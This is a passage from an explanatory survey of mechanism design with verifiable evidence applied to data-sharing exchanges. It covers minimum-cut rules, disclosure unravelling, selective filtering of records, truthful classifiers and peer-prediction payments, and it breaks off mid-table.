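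When the revelation principle holds, the operator only needs to compare honest rules. Each pair of types then gives at most one simple constraint: if the first can pass as the second, the first must get an outcome it likes at least as much as the second's. If all types also have the same preferences, Zhang and colleagues turn the search into a minimum-cut problem, which well-known algorithms solve quickly. A minimum cut is the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. Here, each type has a chain of links, one for each outcome. Cutting a link gives the type that outcome, and the link's weight measures how undesirable this is for the operator. Extra links that cannot be cut ensure that no type gets a worse outcome than a type it can imitate.

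If types have different preferences, the operator can still find the best randomised rule efficiently by linear programming, but finding the best rule without randomisation is NP-hard again, even with three outcomes. The hospitals' problem is easier because they want the same thing whatever their patients' results, although this also ruled out separating them with a menu of quotas. If hospitals also differ in their costs or needs, the operator may face the harder problem.

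The minimum-cut algorithm has two limits that matter for data exchanges. When the nested range condition fails, it still runs but returns only the best honest rule, which in the two-fakes example means admitting everybody or nobody. It is also fast only relative to the number of types. Twenty patient records with ten yes-or-no fields each can take $2^{200}$ forms, far too many to list. An operator would first have to reduce each dataset to a few figures, such as the number of records, and the algorithm could then do nothing about lies that leave those figures unchanged.

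### Evidence instead of reports

Green and Laffont take the sets of feasible reports as given. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, start instead from the documents or objects that a person can show. In their example, an archaeologist may have found a rare coin. If he has it, he can show it or hide it. If he doesn't, he can't show it, but he also can't prove that he isn't hiding one. Nobody can force him to produce the coin, so any rule has to leave that choice to him.

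Let $E^\theta$ be the set of things that type $\theta$ could present, where one "thing" may be a whole bundle of documents. Bull and Watson call the evidence normal if each type has some most informative presentation $e^\theta$, such that

$$e^\theta \in E^{\theta'} \;\Rightarrow\; E^\theta \subseteq E^{\theta'}.$$

Anyone who can present $e^\theta$ can therefore present everything else that type $\theta$ could. Normality holds if people can always present everything they have at once.

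When participants can't submit all their evidence, the best evidence to send can depend on whom the operator wants to reward. Suppose an exchange accepts only one file from each hospital. The first hospital has a heart-ward file, the second has a lung-ward file, and the third has both. If the operator wants to reward the first and third hospitals but not the second, the third must send its heart file to distinguish itself from the second. If the operator wants to reward the second and third but not the first, the third must send its lung file. Letting hospitals submit both files solves the problem, but a limit on file size or a privacy rule could prevent this in a real exchange.

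Bull and Watson prove two versions of the revelation principle. With any kind of evidence, an operator can achieve any attainable outcome with a rule under which contributors state their types honestly and attach some evidence. But the evidence that a type attaches may depend on the operator's aim, as it did for the hospital with two files. If the evidence is normal, every type can attach its most informative presentation, whatever the aim. Normality also restores the nested range condition. If one type can claim to be another only by presenting that type's most informative evidence, then a type that can imitate a second type can also imitate any third type that the second can imitate.

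For a contributor that can only drop records, the complete dataset is the most informative presentation. In the two-fakes case, the evidence is also normal if the operator cares only about the number of genuine records. The best that a hospital with 18 can show is a file of 20 that passes, and any hospital able to produce such a file has at least 18. The chain broke earlier because, under the rule, a file of 20 counted as a claim to hold 20 genuine records, when it proves only that the hospital has at least 18.

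This stops working if the operator cares about the contents of the records, as it would when estimating a treatment's effect. If a file of 20 records passes, at least 18 of them are genuine, but the operator can't tell which 18. A hospital with different findings could have submitted the same file, with a different two records faked. But that second hospital might be unable to submit some of the other files the first could have submitted, so the file isn't a most informative presentation.

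The order in which people present evidence also matters when they can't present everything at once. In *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability*, Deneckere and Severinov (2008) prove an extended revelation principle for participants who can send any combination of their messages. If some combinations are impossible, rules that collect everything in one step may not be enough. If the operator can punish each participant, it can have them first choose from menus and then ask them for particular proofs. If it can't punish them, a longer exchange in which participants reveal their evidence gradually can achieve more. Deneckere and Severinov see this as a foundation for a theory of debate.

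Bull and Watson give an example of why it matters whether claims come before evidence. Two people know which of three states is true, X, Y or Z, and the first should receive a prize at the second's expense in X and Z but not in Y. The second holds document Q in state X, document R in state Z, and both in state Y, but can show only one. If both act at the same time, no rule works, because in state Y the second doesn't know whether to disprove a claim of X or a claim of Z. If the first must make a claim before the second shows a document, a rule can work, because the second can answer a false claim of X with R and a false claim of Z with Q.

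### When other contributors know the truth

With several informed participants, the operator can use each one's evidence to check the others' claims. It can easily create a truthful equilibrium by fining everyone heavily whenever their reports disagree, but then any lie they all agree on is also an equilibrium. The literature on implementation with evidence therefore requires every equilibrium to lead to the outcome the operator wants. It usually assumes that all the participants know the true state and only the operator doesn't.

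Without evidence, an operator can meet this demand only if people's preferences vary with the truth in a way economists call Maskin monotonicity. If an outcome is right in one state and wrong in another, somebody must like it less, compared with some alternative, in the second state. Hospitals want the same things whatever they find, so the operator would have to treat every state alike.

Kartik and Tercieux (2008), in *Implementation with Evidence*, replace the requirement with a weaker one, evidence-monotonicity. It applies the same test to combinations of outcomes and evidence, as if the operator could choose both. A document that a participant can show freely in one state but cannot show in another can then substitute for a change in preferences. They prove that evidence-monotonicity is necessary, and that it is sufficient with three or more participants if no outcome is ever the favourite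 of all, or of all but one. In one of their examples, which is close to data sharing, workers can prove any part of what they produced, but no more.

Kartik and Tercieux also find that, under these conditions, even a slight preference for honesty in one participant makes every goal attainable. The result again depends on participants knowing the truth about one another. Most hospitals in an exchange probably dislike lying, but few could say how many genuine records another one holds.

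Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, give a simpler condition, called measurability. If the operator wants different outcomes in two states, at least one participant must have different evidence in those states. When preferences don't depend on the state, no rule can succeed unless this condition holds. The condition is also sufficient, whatever the preferences, if there are three or more participants and the operator can make small payments. An earlier version, Lipman and Ben-Porath (2010), *Implementation with Partial Provability*, adds that the results still hold if people can forge evidence, as long as forging costs something. That could help with a hospital that already has its data, but a hospital that still has to collect data saves money by forging it.

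### Sorting lies by who can refute them

Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023) show in *Direct Implementation with Evidence* that measurability is enough even with two participants, if the evidence is normal and the operator can impose fines. Each participant makes one claim about the state and presents one bundle of evidence. The fines depend on who, if anyone, could disprove a false claim.

In their example, a government wants to approve a building project if its environmental threat is low, shrink it if the threat is medium and scrap it if the threat is high. The threat is medium. A construction firm and an environmental group both know this, but only the firm has a study that rules out a low threat.

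- A claim by the group that the threat is low is **other-refutable**, because the firm can disprove it.
- The same claim by the firm is **self-refutable**, because only the firm's own study disproves it.
- A claim by either that the threat is high is **nonrefutable**. Nothing that anybody holds contradicts it. But if the threat were high, both would have proof of it, and neither does.

Banerjee and colleagues measure fines in units of the most a participant could gain from a change of outcome. With three participants, anyone whose claim is disproved pays 7 to each participant who disproves it. Participants pay 3 if their claim implies that someone has evidence which that person doesn't present. They also pay 1 for each other participant whose claim disagrees with theirs about what evidence they themselves hold. If any claim lacks support, everyone pays a fine of at most 1, which shrinks as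 their evidence rules out more possibilities.

The first fine eliminates other-refutable lies, because whoever can disprove one earns money by doing so. A nonrefutable lie always lacks support, so it brings the second fine and triggers the last one, which gives everyone a reason to present all their evidence. The liar can then escape the second fine by switching to the truth, which that evidence supports.

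That leaves self-refutable lies. Withholding evidence would leave the other participants' claims unsupported, so the firm presents its study. The group's claim must agree with the study, so if the firm still claims that the threat is low, it contradicts the group's claim about the firm's own evidence and pays a penalty. In equilibrium, everyone tells the truth and nobody pays anything.

A fabricated record is normally a nonrefutable lie. A hospital with 18 patients that claims 20 can show any of its 18 genuine records, but it could also do that if it had 20, so nothing it holds contradicts the claim, just as nothing the archaeologist holds proves that he has no coin. Hiding records is a self-refutable lie, because a hospital with 20 patients that claims 18 holds two records that would disprove the claim. Some fabrications fall into the other groups. If a hospital copies records from another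 member, that member may be able to expose it, and a hospital's private admissions log might show that an invented patient never came.

The operator can catch a nonrefutable lie only by noticing that supporting evidence is missing, so it needs evidence that comes only with genuine records, such as a signed consent form or a measuring device's log. If the only evidence for a patient is a row in the submitted file, the hospital can type that row itself, so a hospital with 18 patients can show everything that one with 20 can. Measurability then fails, and no system of fines can separate the two. With a check that misses two fakes, the hospital can support a claim of up to two more patients than it has.

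Even good evidence may not be enough to tell two states apart if it turns up by chance. In an example from *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (Banerjee and Chen, 2022), a plaintiff finds strong evidence 60% of the time if the damage was medium and 40% of the time if it was high. The strong evidence rules out low damage but doesn't distinguish medium from high. A plaintiff with medium damage can withhold it a third of the times they find it, and so present it exactly as often as an honest plaintiff with high damage. Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception and prove that no rule can separate the two states if such a deception exists.

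Datasets are this kind of chance evidence. A hospital can make a treatment that works for 60% of patients appear to work for only 40% by hiding five of every nine successes at random, as long as nobody knows how many patients the hospital treated. A contributor that can invent records has even more freedom, because it can draw them from a bell curve around any mean.

Banerjee and Chen also prove that if no perfect deception exists, an operator can separate the states even when no single document disproves the lie. Their method relies on bets by another participant who knows the truth. They illustrate this with a deck missing one black card. Someone who knows this can bet on a random draw, winning 99 cents if the card is red and losing a dollar if it is black. With a full deck, the bet loses half a cent on average, but with the black card missing, it gains about one and a half cents. The bettor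 has to know that a card is missing but doesn't have to inspect the deck.

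## Filtering: leaving out genuine records

In the model of the 25 hospitals, a hospital that left out genuine records only wasted money, because all it wanted was an accurate estimate. A drug company that contributes trial results on its own product wants the other members to think well of the drug, and some of its genuine records make the drug look worse. Suppose the company can leave records out but can't invent or alter any.

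### Why silence can give a contributor away

In the simplest case, the company has a single report that proves what its drug is worth. That value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The company can submit the report or withhold it, and the other members give the company a reward equal to what they then expect the drug to be worth.

If everyone knows that a company has a report, the company can't gain by withholding it. Suppose companies whose drugs are worth less than 0.6 stay silent. A silent company then earns 0.3, the average for that group, so a company with a drug worth 0.5 does better by submitting its report. At any cut-off $t$ above zero, silent companies earn $t/2$, so every company whose drug is worth between $t/2$ and $t$ does better by submitting. The only stable cut-off is therefore zero, where every company submits except perhaps one with a worthless drug.

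Grossman and Milgrom both made this argument in 1981 about sellers who know how good their products are, and economists call it unravelling. The Cournot firms with verifiable accounts had to open them one after another for the same reason. In a data exchange, an operator who knew which records existed would not have to compel anyone to submit them, because it could assume the worst about any missing record.

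This depends on the assumption that everyone knows the seller is informed, as Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) point out in *Evidence Games*. Dye (1985) dropped that assumption.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

Suppose the company has a report with probability $q$ and otherwise has nothing to show. Companies with reports submit them if the drug is worth more than some cut-off $t$. The silent companies are now a mixture. A share $1-q$ have no report, and their drugs are worth 0.5 on average. A share $qt$ are hiding a bad report, and their drugs are worth $t/2$ on average. Silence therefore earns

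$$\frac{(1-q)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + qt\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-q) + qt}.$$

A company exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so this fraction has to equal $t$. Multiplying out gives

$$q t^2 + 2(1-q)t - (1-q) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{\sqrt{1-q}}{1+\sqrt{1-q}}.$$

With $q = 0.75$, the equation is $3t^2 + 2t - 1 = 0$, so the cut-off is one third. A company that has a report hides it if its drug is worth less than one third. Half of all companies are silent, and half of those are hiding a report.

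The cut-off falls slowly as reports become more common. If 90% of companies have a report, those whose drugs are worth less than 0.24 still hide it. If 99% have one, the cut-off is 0.09, so the worst 9% of results stay hidden even though only 1% of companies have no report.

Companies with no reports lose from this, because their drugs are worth 0.5 on average but they receive one third. Companies that hide reports gain, because their drugs are worth one sixth on average and they also receive one third. With $q = 0.75$ the two groups are the same size, so the total loss equals the total gain. Hart and colleagues point out that this balance holds generally when members reward a contributor with the value they expect. The average reward is then the same in every equilibrium, and hiding evidence only changes who receives it.

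### Dropping records until the rest looks right

A contributor with a large dataset can submit all of it, none of it, or any part of it. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) studies datasets so large that the proportions in the full dataset match the true ones exactly, so the contributor knows the truth. The other members know neither the truth nor how many records the contributor started with.

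In one of Gao's examples, a seller wants to prove that its forecasting algorithm is good. A poor rain-forecasting algorithm, for instance, often predicts rain on days that stay dry. The table shows what a seller of a poor algorithm does with 900 genuine test results.

| Test result | Good algorithm | Poor algorithm | Records held | Records submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast dry, stayed dry | 60% | 40% | 360 | 360 |
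| Forecast rain, it rained | 20% | 20% | 180 | 120 |
| Forecast rain, stayed dry | 10% | 30% | 270 | 60 |
| Forecast dry, it rained | 10% | 10% | 90 | 60 |
| Total | | | 900 | 600 |

The seller drops most of its false alarms but keeps some failures of each kind, because a submission with no failures would not look like any real algorithm's results. It also drops 60 successes, so that the 600 remaining records have exactly the proportions of a good algorithm's results.

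The seller needed 1.5 times as many records as an honest seller of a good algorithm would have needed to submit the same file. The limit came from the correct forecasts of dry weather, which are 1.5 times as common with a good algorithm. In general, if $f_j(d)$ is the frequency of result $d$ when the truth is $j$, a contributor that wants to pass off $j$ as $k$ needs

$$r_j(k) = \max_d \frac{f_k(d)}{f_j(d)}$$

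times as much data. Gao proves that these ratios are all that matters about the frequencies. The hospital that made a 60% success rate look like 40% by hiding five of every nine successes also faced a ratio of 1.5, because it needed failures to make up 60% of its records instead of 40%.

Honest contributors with little data suffer most from this. Suppose that good and poor algorithms are equally common, and that sellers have up to 1,000 records, with sizes near 500 the most likely. Suppose also that every seller of a poor algorithm imitates a good one as far as its records allow. A good-looking file of more than 667 records must then come from a good algorithm, because faking it would have taken more than 1,000. By Gao's formula, the probability that such a file is genuine is 73% for 600 records, 57% for 500 and 31% for 300. A buyer would therefore trust an honest seller with a good algorithm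 and 300 records less than a seller picked at random, whose algorithm is good with probability 50%.

When algorithms come in three grades, a seller with a better algorithm can earn less. Gao's medium algorithm misses rain 5% of the time, while the good and poor ones both miss it 10% of the time. Because the medium algorithm produces too few of these misses, sellers who use it to imitate the good algorithm need twice as many records as the dataset they are imitating. Sellers of the poor algorithm need only 1.5 times as many. If each seller has 1,000 records, the seller of the poor algorithm earns more than the seller of the medium one.

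Nobody can detect this kind of filtering from the submitted file alone, because the file looks just like an honest one. As Gao notes, an observer needs some idea of how many records the contributor should have. The more certain that number is, the less a contributor can gain by dropping records, and if everyone knows the number, unravelling resumes.

A result that only a good product can produce would also stop the imitation, since the ratio would then be infinite. Banerjee and Chen make a similar point about a plaintiff with medium damage, who could imitate a case of high damage by withholding evidence. If high damage occasionally produces a document that medium damage never does, the plaintiff can no longer reproduce the pattern exactly, however rare the document is. This helps less in a small dataset, because a result that occurs once in 100 records will be absent from most honest submissions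 of 20.

### Does it help to announce the rule in advance?

In the examples so far, members drew the best conclusion they could from what they received. An operator could instead publish a rule and keep to it, even when it would later prefer otherwise. It might promise to treat contributors that submit bad results leniently.

Hart and colleagues illustrate this idea with a dean who wants to pay a professor exactly what the professor is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their worth, and they are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. If the dean promises nothing in advance, professors with good evidence show it and receive 90. The others show nothing and receive 50, their average worth.

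The dean wants to see bad evidence so that he can pay the professors who have it less, but they will show it only if he pays them at least as much as professors who show nothing. If he promised 52 for bad evidence and 48 for none, they would show it. But they are worth 30, so they would be even more overpaid than before, while the professors without evidence would be more underpaid. The dean's average squared error would rise from 150 to 193.

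Hart and colleagues prove that in a wide class of such problems, too, the best rule an operator could commit to gives the same outcome as equilibrium play without commitment. The result requires that every contributor wants as high a reward as possible, whatever its evidence, and can submit everything it has. It also requires that, for any mix of contributors, the operator has one ideal reward and likes others less the further they are from it.

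The result also relies on a slight bias towards the truth: a contributor that gains nothing by hiding evidence shows all of it, and the operator takes an unexpected submission at face value. Without this bias, there can be equilibria in which nobody shows any evidence because the operator would distrust anyone who did. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) reaches the same outcome in almost all of these games by instead ruling out any equilibrium that a group of contributors could profitably abandon together. The bias helps less when the operator must choose from a finite list of actions, such as admitting or refusing. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Action Evidence Games* (2020) shows that an equilibrium consistent with the bias may then not exist.

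Hart and colleagues apply their theorem to a defendant's right to silence and conclude that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from silence. By the same reasoning, an exchange that promised to ignore gaps in a submission would throw away useful information and gain nothing.

*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the result to several contributors who compete for something, such as departments that all want the one post a dean can fill. In equilibrium, some departments look alike to the dean. Those that deserve better than the group's average would prove it if they could, so they must lack the evidence, and no rule can supply it. Those that deserve worse may have evidence, but the dean would have to reward them for showing it, which defeats the purpose of learning that they deserve less. The operator can therefore find the best rule by analysing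 each contributor separately, as if that contributor were trying to persuade a single listener.

This separation requires each contributor's private information to be independent of everyone else's. Hospitals that study the same treatment violate this condition, because much about one hospital's results can be predicted from another's. An operator that ignored this connection would lose its best source of information.

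Commitment also becomes valuable when contributors want different things. In another of Hart and colleagues' examples, half the professors have no evidence, are worth 60 and want as much as they can get. The other half have bad evidence and are worth 30, but want a salary near 50 because more pay would bring duties they dislike. Without a promise, nobody shows evidence and everyone receives 45. If the dean commits to paying 30 for bad evidence and 70 for none, the second group has no reason to hide its evidence, since both salaries are 20 away from the 50 it wants. The dean then pays that group correctly and the other 10 too much. The promise must be binding, because once the dean knows that a professor has no evidence, he would rather pay 60.

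*The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) shows more generally that commitment adds nothing if contributors have finitely many options and the operator's best attainable result changes smoothly as it adjusts the rule. Commitment can help when a tiny change in the rule would make contributors switch to hiding evidence, as the second group would if the dean paid 69 instead of 70 for no evidence.

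### When someone has to pay for the evidence first

Unlike the dean's professors, who already have their evidence, hospitals have to collect theirs. This makes commitment valuable again even if the hospitals all want the same thing. Under the minimum-contribution rule, the operator threatens to withhold the pool from any hospital that submits fewer than 20 records. But once the records are in, copying them takes no effort, and an operator who wants the smallest total loss would rather share them with everybody. If the hospitals expect this, the result is the same as under plain pooling, a total loss of 26 instead of 10.

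Preusser finds a similar effect in a model where someone acquires information to support a proposal. The best rule sometimes rejects a proposal that the decision-maker would by then prefer to accept, and sometimes accepts one it would prefer to reject, so it works only if the decision-maker is bound by it.

The need to collect evidence also complicates what an operator should ask for. *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) studies an agent who chooses how to search for evidence without knowing what the search will find, and can then hide part of what it finds. In general, the best procedure can take seven steps. The agent describes its situation, the operator recommends a way to search, and the agent searches. The agent then reports what it found, the operator requests a specific piece of evidence, the agent shows some evidence, and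 the operator decides. The operator may have to choose its request at random so that the agent can't predict it.

Two of these steps are unnecessary if, whatever the agent finds, it has one item that proves it has all the others. The operator can then always ask for that item, regardless of what either of them wants, so the agent doesn't need to report its findings and the operator doesn't need to choose among them. Collection costs don't change this result. For a contributor that can only drop records, the complete dataset is such an item, so an exchange can ask every contributor for all its records. It still has to set rewards that make full submission worthwhile.

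### Rewards that never fall when a record is added

A rule is proof against filtering if adding genuine records to a submission never lowers the reward. Write $r(X)$ for the reward for submitting dataset $X$. The requirement is

$$S \subseteq X \;\Rightarrow\; r(S) \le r(X).$$

Payment by the number of records or the number of successes meets this condition. Payment by the success rate doesn't, because a contributor can raise the rate by dropping failures. A reward for resembling a test set that the contributor has seen also fails the condition, because the contributor can drop records that don't match.

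Because any subset of a dataset is a feasible report, an operator can repair a rule that fails the test. It pays for each submission the most that any part of it would have earned:

$$r^*(X) = \max_{S \subseteq X} r(S).$$

In effect, the operator filters the data itself, so contributors have no reason to filter it first. They earn the same rewards as before, but the operator now sees all the data. The repair also shows how poor the original rule was. If an exchange pays a hospital according to the average improvement of the patients it reports, the hospital earns the most by reporting only its most improved patient. Under the repaired rule, the hospital reports every patient, but its payment explicitly depends only on the most improved one.

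The 20-record minimum of Chen and colleagues also meets the condition, and it is efficient as long as hospitals can only drop records.

That result assumes that hospitals care only about their own error and costs. The reward stays the same when a hospital adds a twenty-first record, so a hospital with an outside motive can choose which 20 to send. If it collects 25 records and hides the five lowest, its loss goes up by about 0.05, and the average it reports is about 3.5 points too high. If it collects 40 and submits the upper half, its loss goes up by about 0.19, and the average it reports is about 8 points too high. Each of the other hospitals then has a loss of about 0.50 instead of 0.40.

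Hiding a record therefore costs no more than collecting a replacement. Gao's seller bears the same kind of cost when it uses 900 records to achieve what 600 could. Hiding records at least costs something, whereas a hospital that could alter its figures would get the same 8 points for free. But the cost would be negligible to a company with a lot of money at stake in a drug.

### Classifiers for people who leave things out

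In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) apply the same condition to decisions based on machine learning. In their setting, people leave out fields of a form instead of whole records. American colleges, for example, accept either SAT or ACT scores. An applicant who has taken both tests can leave out the worse score, and the college can't distinguish this applicant from someone who took only one.

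A college that accepts applicants with a high ACT score and no SAT score must also accept those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score, because they can leave the SAT score out. The college could prevent this by rejecting every incomplete application if nobody had an honest reason for a missing score. But some applicants do, and, as in Dye's model, the college can't tell them apart from those who are hiding a low score.

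Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if leaving out a field never turns a rejection into an acceptance. They propose three ways to build one:

- **MinCut** finds the most accurate truthful classifier for the cases in its training data, by the minimum-cut method that also solves the more general problem of partial verification.
- **Hill-Climbing** trains several classifiers, each of which uses its own set of fields and rejects anyone who lacks one of them. An applicant gets the best result that any of them gives. Every truthful classifier can take this form.
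- **Incentive-Compatible Logistic Regression** adds up a score in which every field counts for zero or more, so leaving one out never helps. If high values of a field are a bad sign, the method can add a reversed copy of the field, on which low values earn points.

To test these methods, the researchers used credit applications from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan. They balanced each dataset so that half the applicants deserved approval, so guessing would be right half the time. They then deleted some values at random to create gaps that applicants hadn't chosen, and worked out which fields each applicant would do best to withhold. The table gives the results with 20% of values missing, all fields in use and numerical fields sorted into categories. The ordinary method is logistic regression that fills gaps with an average or the most common value.

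| Credit data | Ordinary method, nobody withholds | Ordinary method, applicants withhold | Incentive-compatible method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

When applicants withhold fields, the ordinary method does no better than guessing in Poland and Taiwan. Applicants whose true value is worse than average leave it out, and the method fills in the average. The incentive-compatible method performs 0.4 to 3 percentage points worse than the ordinary method when everyone is honest, but it protects against losses of up to 28 points.

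The other two methods have more trouble with long forms. With all fields in use, MinCut is right only 50% to 55% of the time, because it can't classify combinations missing from its training data. Hill-Climbing works well if it uses only a few fields, and scores 79.2% on the Australian data with four. A common alternative is to train a separate ordinary model for each pattern of missing fields, but its score on the same data falls from 80.8% to 54.5% when applicants withhold information.

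These simulations assume that every applicant knows the classifier and responds perfectly, so real losses might be smaller. The methods also learn from data that nobody had a reason to distort, which a new exchange may not have. And they disadvantage people with honest gaps in their records, such as immigrants without a credit history. Krishnaswamy and colleagues see this as partly unavoidable, because if applicants could win approval with a blank form, everyone would submit one.

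### Making omissions visible

Filtering is much harder when the operator knows how many records should exist. Suppose an exchange wants to use trial results to tell a good drug, which helps 60% of patients, from a poor one, which helps 40%. A company with a good drug treats 100 patients and reports 60 successes and 40 failures. A company with a poor drug treats 150 patients, has 60 successes and 90 failures, and hides 50 of the failures. The two submissions are identical, so the exchange cannot tell the drugs apart unless it knows how many patients each company treated. Krishnaswamy and colleagues mention earlier work by Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer on this type of problem, in which good and bad agents draw samples from different distributions and can misreport what they drew.

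Now suppose that each company must register its trial before it starts, listing the 100 patients it will treat. The operator counts every missing patient as a failure and approves the drug if there are more than 50 successes. Hiding failures then has no effect on the decision, while hiding successes can only make approval less likely. Because of chance, a poor drug is still approved about 2% of the time and a good one is rejected about 3% of the time.

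Some patients will drop out for honest reasons, and this rule counts them as failures too. If a tenth of all patients leave, a good drug will have about 54 recorded successes and a poor one about 36. The operator can lower the pass mark to 45 and still make either mistake less than 5% of the time. Companies with an unusual number of honest dropouts would still be penalized.

Registration can't remove every innocent explanation for missing results. If 1% of registered studies produce no results for honest reasons, and the operator can't tell which ones, companies can still hide results worth less than 0.09, by Dye's formula. Companies can also get around a register by collecting data first and registering afterwards, once they know which patients to name. So someone other than the companies needs to keep the register, and companies must register before they collect the data. Epic's Cosmos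 needs a register less, because it collects its members' data automatically.

Contributors may also have good reasons to withhold some records, such as privacy or trade secrets. It then matters whether they withheld only what they were entitled to. *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (2022) offers a solution for lawsuits, in which one side must hand over every relevant document but wants to keep the rest private. The method requires a trusted third party, which receives the complete archive but doesn't have to understand it.

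The owner of the archive marks the documents it considers relevant. The third party provisionally treats the rest as irrelevant and looks for critical documents. A document is critical if a simple classifier could still count it as relevant when the labels of all the others are fixed. The other side receives only the marked and critical documents, and labels them itself. A court settles any disagreement. Finally, the third party releases every remaining document that could still be relevant given the confirmed labels.

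Suppose software gives each document a score, and the relevant documents all lie on one side of an unknown cut-off. The archive has documents with scores of 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and only 7, 8 and 9 are relevant. An honest owner marks those three. The only critical document is 6, since the cut-off could lie just below it. The other side looks at 6 and confirms that it is irrelevant. Documents 1, 2 and 4 must then be irrelevant too, so they stay private.

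If the owner leaves out 7 and marks only 8 and 9, 7 becomes the critical document, and the other side sees it and recognises it as relevant. No document has been confirmed as irrelevant, so the third party has to release the whole archive. If the owner leaves out 8 instead, no cut-off fits its labels, and the third party again releases everything. Honest marking therefore keeps the most documents private. The paper proves this for any number of dimensions, provided a flat boundary separates the relevant documents from the rest. It also proves that no other method that guarantees to deliver all the relevant documents could reveal fewer irrelevant ones.

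A hospital could use the same procedure to share its heart patients' records without sharing its psychiatric files. It would have to give the third party a complete export of its database, and the third party would not see any record the hospital had deleted beforehand. But the hospital could not dispute which records to include if it had to export all of them, and the third party could compare the size of the export with the hospital's admissions or billing totals.

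## Fabrication: rewarding agreement with other contributors' data

A company that can only omit records still needs genuine ones to choose from. Now suppose contributors can submit anything they like. Each already holds some data, so collection costs don't matter yet. The operator has no genuine data of its own and can judge a submission only by comparing it with the others.

### Why honest datasets predict one another

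Suppose a coin's chance of heads may be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two people each flip it once in private. Before flipping, each puts the other's chance of getting heads at one half. Someone who gets heads has some reason to think that the coin favours heads, and now puts the other's chance at two thirds. Neither flip affects the other, but both depend on the same unknown chance of heads.

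This lets an operator pay for honesty without learning the coin's bias. The operator treats a report of heads as a forecast that the other person has heads with probability 2/3, and a report of tails as a forecast of 1/3. The operator then pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the other person reported. If the other person is honest, someone who flipped heads earns −0.64 on average by reporting heads and −0.87 by reporting tails. The operator can add a constant to make the payments positive.

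Economists call this peer prediction. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) notes that their method requires full knowledge of the prior, meaning what everyone believed before seeing any data. The method also requires each person's information to be related to the peer's report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a work on AI-assisted economic theory, points out that if the two are unrelated, a constant answer does at least as well as an honest one. For example, if two people flip the same coin and both know it is fair, neither can learn anything about the other's flip from their own.

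Rewarding plain agreement is simpler, but it doesn't encourage honesty. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of two people who are rewarded if they give a picture the same label. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species. Data contributors can face the same incentive. Suppose a contributor has three heads in four flips, and the operator pays for each record that matches a randomly chosen record from a peer. Honest records match 58% of the time, but four heads would match 67% of the time, so the contributor has a reason to change its one tail to a head.

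### Paying for information about the other datasets

Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, extend the idea from single answers to whole datasets. Let $D_i$ be one contributor's submission, $D_{-i}$ everybody else's, and $\theta$ the unknown quantity that all the data depend on. Write $p(\theta)$ for the prior and $p(\theta \mid D)$ for what someone who had seen only the dataset $D$ would believe. The pointwise mutual information between the submission and the rest is

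$$PMI(D_i, D_{-i}) = \int \frac{p(\theta \mid D_i)\, p(\theta \mid D_{-i})}{p(\theta)}\, d\theta = \frac{p(D_{-i} \mid D_i)}{p(D_{-i})}.$$

The second form is the factor by which seeing the submission multiplies the probability of the others' data. The contributor's score is the logarithm of this factor.

Suppose a contributor and its peer each get three heads in four flips of the coin. The information is 1.59, so the score is 0.46. If the contributor instead reports one head in four flips, the information is 0.63 and the score is −0.45.

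The contributor doesn't know the peer's result when it submits, so it has to consider the average reward over all the results the peer might have. The table gives this average for a contributor that really has three heads in four flips, assuming that the peer is honest and also has four flips.

| Report | Score if the peer has 3 in 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 heads in 4 | 0.33 | −0.07 |
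| 3 heads in 4 (honest) | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 2 heads in 4 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 1 head in 4 | −0.45 | −0.48 |
| 6 heads in 8 (every flip sent twice) | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Duplication raises the reward if the peer has the same result, but lowers it by more if the peer has a different one. The average penalty is small here because the peer's four flips are a weak check. Against a peer with thousands of flips, the average reward would be 0.36 for the honest report and 0.26 for the duplicated one.

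Honesty is best in general because the score is $\log p(D_{-i} \mid D_i) - \log p(D_{-i})$. The contributor can't influence the second term. The first is a score for a forecast of the others' data, and with logarithmic scores nobody can do better on average than to forecast what they really believe. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, write out the short proof. A contributor that holds $D$ and submits $D'$ loses, on average,

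$$\int p(D_{-i} \mid D)\, \log \frac{p(D_{-i} \mid D)}{p(D_{-i} \mid D')}\, dD_{-i}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one forecast is from another, and it is never negative.

Chen, Shen and Zheng explain the result through the data-processing inequality. The score for honest reporting, averaged over all the datasets a contributor might hold, equals the mutual information between its data and everyone else's. Processing the data before submission can't add information about the others' data that wasn't already there. A model fitted to real records gets all its information from them, so the records it generates add none. Chen, Qi and colleagues make the same point about deleting or reweighting records without any outside signal of their quality.

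### The hospitals' fakes under this payment

The score works well against the fakes that got past the 20-record minimum. Suppose the 25 hospitals agree in advance that the true effect follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10. The other 24 hospitals submit a total of 480 honest records.

| What the hospital holds | What it submits | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 records | All 20 | 1.50 |
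| 20 records | All 20, with 10 added to each | −7.6 |
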